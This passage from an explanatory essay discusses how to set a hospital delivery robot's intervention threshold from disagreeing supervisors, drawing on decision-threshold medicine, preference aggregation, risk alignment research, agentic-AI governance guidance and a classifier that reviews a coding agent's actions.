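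The wording of the question matters, because people's feelings about a robot can change without affecting when they stop it. Gao and colleagues ran their experiment in a small room and a larger one, and told people to stop the robot at the edge of comfort. Room size affected how comfortable people felt, but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. In the hospital, "Which of these would you stop first?" is therefore a better question than "Which of these is less comfortable to watch?"

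### When a check fails

If the same reversals occur on a second showing and concern one kind of pass, the supervisors have different preferences. The engineer can divide them into groups and train a separate score for each. The groups should be based on the reversals or the side-by-side choices, since two people with the same intervention rate may object to different things. Each group then has less data, so it is worth first trying a single score with a separate threshold for each supervisor in each kind of place, such as 3 on the wards and 6 at the dock for A. The engineer cannot tell from the log alone whether A accepts more error at the dock or considers the same pass less serious there. Side-by-side comparisons of ward and dock clips can help settle this.

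Reversals that do not recur point to skill or attention, especially if one supervisor often contradicts earlier decisions on the same clips. The model then needs a separate noise level s_i for that supervisor, and perhaps a lapse rate, and the engineer should be careful about treating the fitted threshold as tolerance. The supervisor who stepped in at 4.2 because of a poor view needs a better camera. Training a robot to stay below 4.2 would fit it to the quality of the picture rather than to the supervisor's tolerance. Chan and colleagues similarly concluded that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than a uniform rule about when to diagnose.

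If several checks fail and neither remedy helps, the engineer should stop using the timing of interventions and learn only from the corrections and the side-by-side comparisons. The drawback is that corrections are an imperfect guide. In the recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, which is why they treat corrections as soft guidance. HG-DAgger, which learns its policy from corrections alone, also did much worse on the motorway than Zhu and colleagues' method. But that comparison used a single expert, so the advantage of using timing could be much smaller, or disappear, in a team that disagrees about what is bad.

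## Choosing whose tolerance the deployed system follows

If the supervisors pass these checks, the hospital has one error score and three thresholds: 3 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C. The finished robot still needs a limit of its own, above which it stops, takes a longer route or calls for help. More data would make the three thresholds more precise but would not show which one the robot should follow.

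### Pooling already makes the choice

An engineer who trains on pooled data has chosen a standard, perhaps without noticing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which standard that is when the data are side-by-side comparisons, which developers commonly use to teach chatbots what people prefer. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. If several people's answers go into one dataset without names, each person's identity is hidden context.

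They prove that the learned scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The Borda count depends on how often an option wins, not on how much anyone gains or loses. In one example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Users gain an average of 1.2 points when the chatbot mentions the grants, but 80% of them prefer an answer without them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

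Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if people's differences from the average have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. The grant example fails the first condition, because the students disagree far more about grants than about most other advice.

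The theorem assumes that people compare pairs of options and that every pair is equally likely to come up, so it does not apply directly to interventions. If A, B and C compare clips side by side, they all choose the same clip as worse, apart from noise, and pooling their answers causes no problem. But those comparisons contain no limit, whereas pooled interventions set one through a different kind of vote. Each stop counts against a type of pass, and each supervisor has as many votes as passes watched, so giving C more shifts could move the learned limit from 5 to 8.

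Turning the pooled log into pairs does not avoid the problem. Suppose the engineer ranks every stopped pass as worse than every allowed one, and supervisors stop a share q of the passes of some type. The usual model for comparisons then gives that type a score of ln(q/(1 − q)), plus a constant. That score depends only on the stop rate, which depends on who was watching. The Borda count itself therefore doesn't apply to interventions, but the broader point still does. If the log omits supervisors' names, the way the hospital collects its data determines how much each person counts.

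### Weighing the harm against the interruption

Doctors have a similar problem when they decide how probable a disease has to be before they treat it, and the answer depends on what they stand to lose. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, and cancer, which they want to be almost certain of before starting chemotherapy. According to the paper, doctors usually weigh the harms and benefits intuitively.

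The same reasoning gives a rule for the robot. Let p be the probability that a pass will cause harm if nobody steps in, L the loss from that harm and c the cost of interrupting. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, and stepping in costs c, so it is worth stepping in when

p × L > c, or p > c/L

If a collision is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the limit is a 2% chance of a collision. If it is 10 times as bad, the limit is 10%.

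The rule assumes that stepping in always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, each interruption prevents half as much harm on average, and the limits double to 4% and 20%. Stepping in can also cause harm, as when the robot stops suddenly in front of someone walking behind it, and c should include that harm.

The medical version allows for more outcomes. *The threshold model revisited* sets it out by comparing the expected value of treating with that of not treating, when the patient may or may not have the disease. The two are equal when

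p = (harm of needless treatment) / (harm of needless treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

For the robot, a needless stop adds a loss of 1, and a needed stop reduces the loss by 50 − 1 = 49. The threshold is 1/(1 + 49), again 2%.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a test, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Similarly, a robot could slow down for a second look when the risk is moderate and stop when it is high.

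People can agree on every probability and still disagree about when to act. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold varies with the weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits. Suppose that A, B and C agree on how likely a pass is to end in a collision once it reaches a given error score, and that every stop costs 1. Their thresholds then imply these losses:

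| Supervisor | Steps in at | Chance of a collision at that score | Loss from a collision that would justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5% | 200 |
| B | 5 | 2% | 50 |
| C | 8 | 16% | 6 |

On this reading, A considers a collision about 30 times as bad as C does, and neither has misjudged the robot.

C's threshold could have other explanations. C may agree with B that a collision costs 50 but wrongly believe that the risk at a score of 8 is 2%. Or C may know the risk but have to walk down two floors to stop the robot, which raises the cost of each stop to 8 and also gives a threshold of 8/50, or 16%. The finished robot should not inherit C's mistaken belief, and it can stop without anyone walking downstairs. The hospital has a reason to consider C's standard only if C disagrees with B about the cost of a collision.

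The engineer can check for mistaken beliefs by asking each supervisor how many of 100 similar passes would end in a collision and comparing the answers with simulator runs. Asking supervisors for their thresholds is not enough. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors predict individual patients' risk inaccurately and that the thresholds they estimate intuitively differ from the ones they act on.

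### Following each user's own tolerance

People who agree on both the probabilities and the losses may still choose differently. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she would rather be safe. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both.

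Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways of designing an assistant. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, while the developers of an "off-the-shelf tool" set or tightly limit its attitude to risk.

The case for treating the system as its user's proxy is strong when the user bears the consequences, as with a dinner booking. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses two further arguments. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a company or regulator that wants to stay neutral might let each user decide how much risk the system takes. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a machine's choices if they had no control over how it chooses.

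Thoma's main objection is that designers and regulators make many choices at once. Suppose software in a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 such emergencies, always taking the chance would save 150 people on average instead of 100, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 1 in 2,000. A designer who considers all 100 cases together has good reason to take the chance every time, even if most users would not.

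A hospital whose robot makes thousands of passes is in the same position as the designer, which favours using the plain rule p > c/L without an extra margin for a cautious user. This argument is strongest when accidents are independent. If a faulty update could make every robot fail on the same day, the hospital has reason to be more careful.

Personal settings can also leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument that each owner of a self-driving car may choose a selfish setting, even though all owners would prefer that everyone chose a more considerate one.

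In the hospital, the nearest equivalent to a personal setting is for the robot to follow the tolerance of whoever is on duty. Its limit would then be 3 on A's shift and 8 on C's, so a patient's safety would depend on which supervisor was working. Defenders of user choice could reply that the hospital should set an outer limit and let supervisors tighten it. With an outer limit of 5, the robot would keep to 3 for A and 5 for C. This protects patients from C's leniency, but the hospital still has to choose the outer limit.

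For products with many users, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest letting users choose among several versions. A travel assistant could come in very cautious, less cautious and risk-neutral versions, each with a published record of how many flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports. Users would compare these records, which is easier than setting a threshold on an unfamiliar scale.

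### The median, the strictest or the most expert supervisor

If the robot must have one limit, the median supervisor's limit is an obvious compromise. As many supervisors would want a stricter robot as a more lenient one, and nobody can gain much by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people may misreport their preferences if they know how a system combines them, because the Borda count sometimes rewards this. Averaging can also reward misreporting. The average of the hospital's thresholds is 5.3, but if A began stopping every pass, A's estimated threshold would drop to 0 and the average to 4.3. The median would stay at 5, as it would if C stopped nothing at all.

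The median depends on whom the hospital happened to hire. If C left and someone with A's threshold took over, the median would drop from 5 to 3, even though the robot and the patients hadn't changed. Like the Borda count in the grant example, the median also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. Neither problem matters much when the harm is small and easy to repair, such as a scratched trolley, so the median is a simple and fair choice in those cases. The hospital should count each supervisor once, however many shifts they work.

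Following the strictest supervisor has more appeal when the possible harm is severe, because no supervisor would have to watch the robot do something they would have stopped. But the limit would tighten as the team grew, so a large hospital would end up with a robot that hardly moves. If supervisors' thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the strictest of 3 people has a threshold of about 3.3 on average, the strictest of 10 has 1.9, and the strictest of 30 has 0.9.

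A low percentile avoids this. On the same curve, the 10th percentile is about 2.4 regardless of team size, and one unusual person affects it less. The hospital should still check that its strict supervisors can see the robot clearly, because a poor camera can also lower a threshold.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer, to reflect disagreement in the data, and can judge an answer by the bottom of its range. They used data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the scores on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. With ordinary training, the harmful answer scored higher than the safe one for 25% of the prompts. This fell to 13% when one version of their method judged answers by the lowest 1% of the range, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness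 questions was two percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The result supports giving weight to the strictest judgements when one kind of error is much worse than the other, though the disagreement was between two sets of instructions, not between strict and lenient people.

The argument for following experts is instead that they should know which errors lead to harm. Since the more experienced people in the tunnel study stepped in later, following experts might well loosen the robot's limit. That could be right if novices stop passes that would have ended safely. But knowing how often a pass ends in a collision does not give an engineer special authority to judge how bad a collision is for the patient.

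The hospital can use the experts' knowledge without adopting their tolerance if experts estimate p and somebody else decides L and c. Suppose the hospital has settled on a loss of 50, so that the limit is a 2% chance of a collision, and the risk doubles with each point around a score of 5. If experts find that the risk at a score of 5 is 1% rather than 2%, the score limit rises from 5 to 6. The robot becomes more lenient because the estimated risk has fallen, while the hospital values a patient's safety as much as before.

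### A limit set by an institution

An institution can apply the same limit on every shift, and the public can hold it accountable for the result. Official guidance from 2026 mostly leaves the choice of limit to institutions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that deploy AI agents to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

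Because users have different appetites for risk, IMDA's framework also says an organisation may let them add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount. This is much like letting A tighten the hospital's limit of 5. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA's May 2026 update to the framework adds case studies and further practices, including some on people's tendency to trust automation too much.

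*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise gives the task to the deployer, who should match intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. It adds that organisations can relax their approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. For the hospital, that should mean updating p as the robot's record improves, without giving less weight to a collision.

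The European Union's AI Act puts the duty on the provider, here the company that makes the robot. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, dated July 2026, the remaining risk of a high-risk system must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The law sets no numerical limit, but it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit, so it is unclear whether the rule p > c/L would satisfy the law.

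According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The main objection to an institutional limit is that an institution can avoid stating one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to keep risks at an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the review called vague and discretionary. It had also set no criteria for the risk that its systems might pursue the wrong goals. An institution may also have a financial interest in where the limit is set. The hospital saves money when deliveries are fast, and the manufacturer sells more robots if they rarely stop.

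Publishing a risk limit would meet much of this objection. The review asks developers to state the most risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. A hospital could commit to no more than one collision in 100,000 passes and publish its collision count each year. Patients and staff could then argue about the limit, and everyone could see whether the hospital had kept to it.

Companies already make choices of this kind for their users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe how the code editor Cursor decides which of its agent's actions to stop. A small AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions that need judgement before they run. It can open the files involved, because a command that looks harmless may run a dangerous script. Its central instruction is to be more lenient when the security stakes are lower.

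When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way without disturbing the user. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of their business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

The company tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples drawn from about 12 hours of work by its own developers. It added artificial cases of rare dangers, such as an agent reading passwords or changing live customer data. It also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier's decisions were split, for example allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, the company took this as a sign that its policy was unclear.

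Auto-review is the default for new users, so a standard developed largely inside one company now applies to many people outside it. The classifier takes each user's request into account, so it adapts to what they intend, but not necessarily to how much they could lose from a mistake. A student's practice project and a bank's payment system could receive similar requests, though a wrong action would do far more damage at the bank. Gomes and McPeak's figures show that the classifier interrupts people less, but they do not report how many harmful actions it let through, so we can't tell from the figures whether it blocks the right actions.

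### The people who bear the harm

The hospital's supervisors are not in the corridor when the robot squeezes past a patient's walking frame. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) argues that people can be at ethical risk from an AI system when they depend on someone else's decisions about it, because the decision-maker may fail to meet responsibilities to them. On this view, patients have a claim to a say in the limit even though they never supervise the robot.

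Researchers can measure the tolerance of people exposed to a system's errors, as Gao and colleagues did with their walking robot. But they measured comfort, and patients may know little about how likely a collision is. Patients might also ask for a robot that takes no risks, because the interruptions burden the hospital rather than them.

The last point is only partly true, since patients also wait for the medicines. The hospital could therefore ask them how many late deliveries they would accept to prevent one collision, instead of asking them to set the limit. If the answer is 50, then L/c is 50 and the limit is a 2% chance of a collision. If patients recovering from hip operations say 200, the limit on their ward is 0.5%. Experts can translate both limits into error scores, so patients never need to judge the robot's driving.

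The answers will vary, and some patients are too ill to give one. The hospital would have to combine the answers it gets, perhaps by taking the median on each ward or a stricter percentile where patients are frail. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's choices in hypothetical gambles do not predict what they choose in reality. The survey would be a rough guide, but its answers would come from the people who could get hurt.

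### Matching the standard to the situation

The options differ most when the person who sets the limit is not the one harmed, and when nobody can undo the harm. If a coding agent makes a bad edit on a developer's own computer and the developer can restore the old version, there seems to be little reason to consider anyone else's tolerance. The developer's tolerance is not enough if the same agent can delete a company's customer records.

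| Situation | Who is exposed | Can the harm be undone? | A reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent edits a personal project with a backup | The user | Yes | The user's own |
| Hospital robot scrapes a trolley | The hospital | Mostly | The median supervisor's |
| Coding agent deletes customer records | Customers | Often not | The company's limit, which users can only tighten |
| Hospital robot passes a frail patient | The patient | Perhaps not | Patients' losses combined with experts' probabilities, under a limit the hospital publishes |

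The cost-based rule already accounts for reversibility, because permanent harm has a larger L. Reversibility deserves extra weight when the probabilities are uncertain, because the hospital may set a limit too high. If it does so for scraped trolleys, it can repair the damage and lower the limit, but with patients it would discover the mistake through an injury that may be permanent.

Before applying any of these standards, the hospital needs to know whether a supervisor's threshold reflects a value or a mistake about risk. Disagreement about how likely a collision is should shrink once everyone sees the same evidence, but disagreement about how bad a collision is may never go away, so the hospital needs a fair way to combine those views. The hospital could show C how often passes at a score of 8 end in a collision in the simulator, then repeat the shared clips. If C's threshold drops from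 8 to 5, the old threshold was a mistake about risk.
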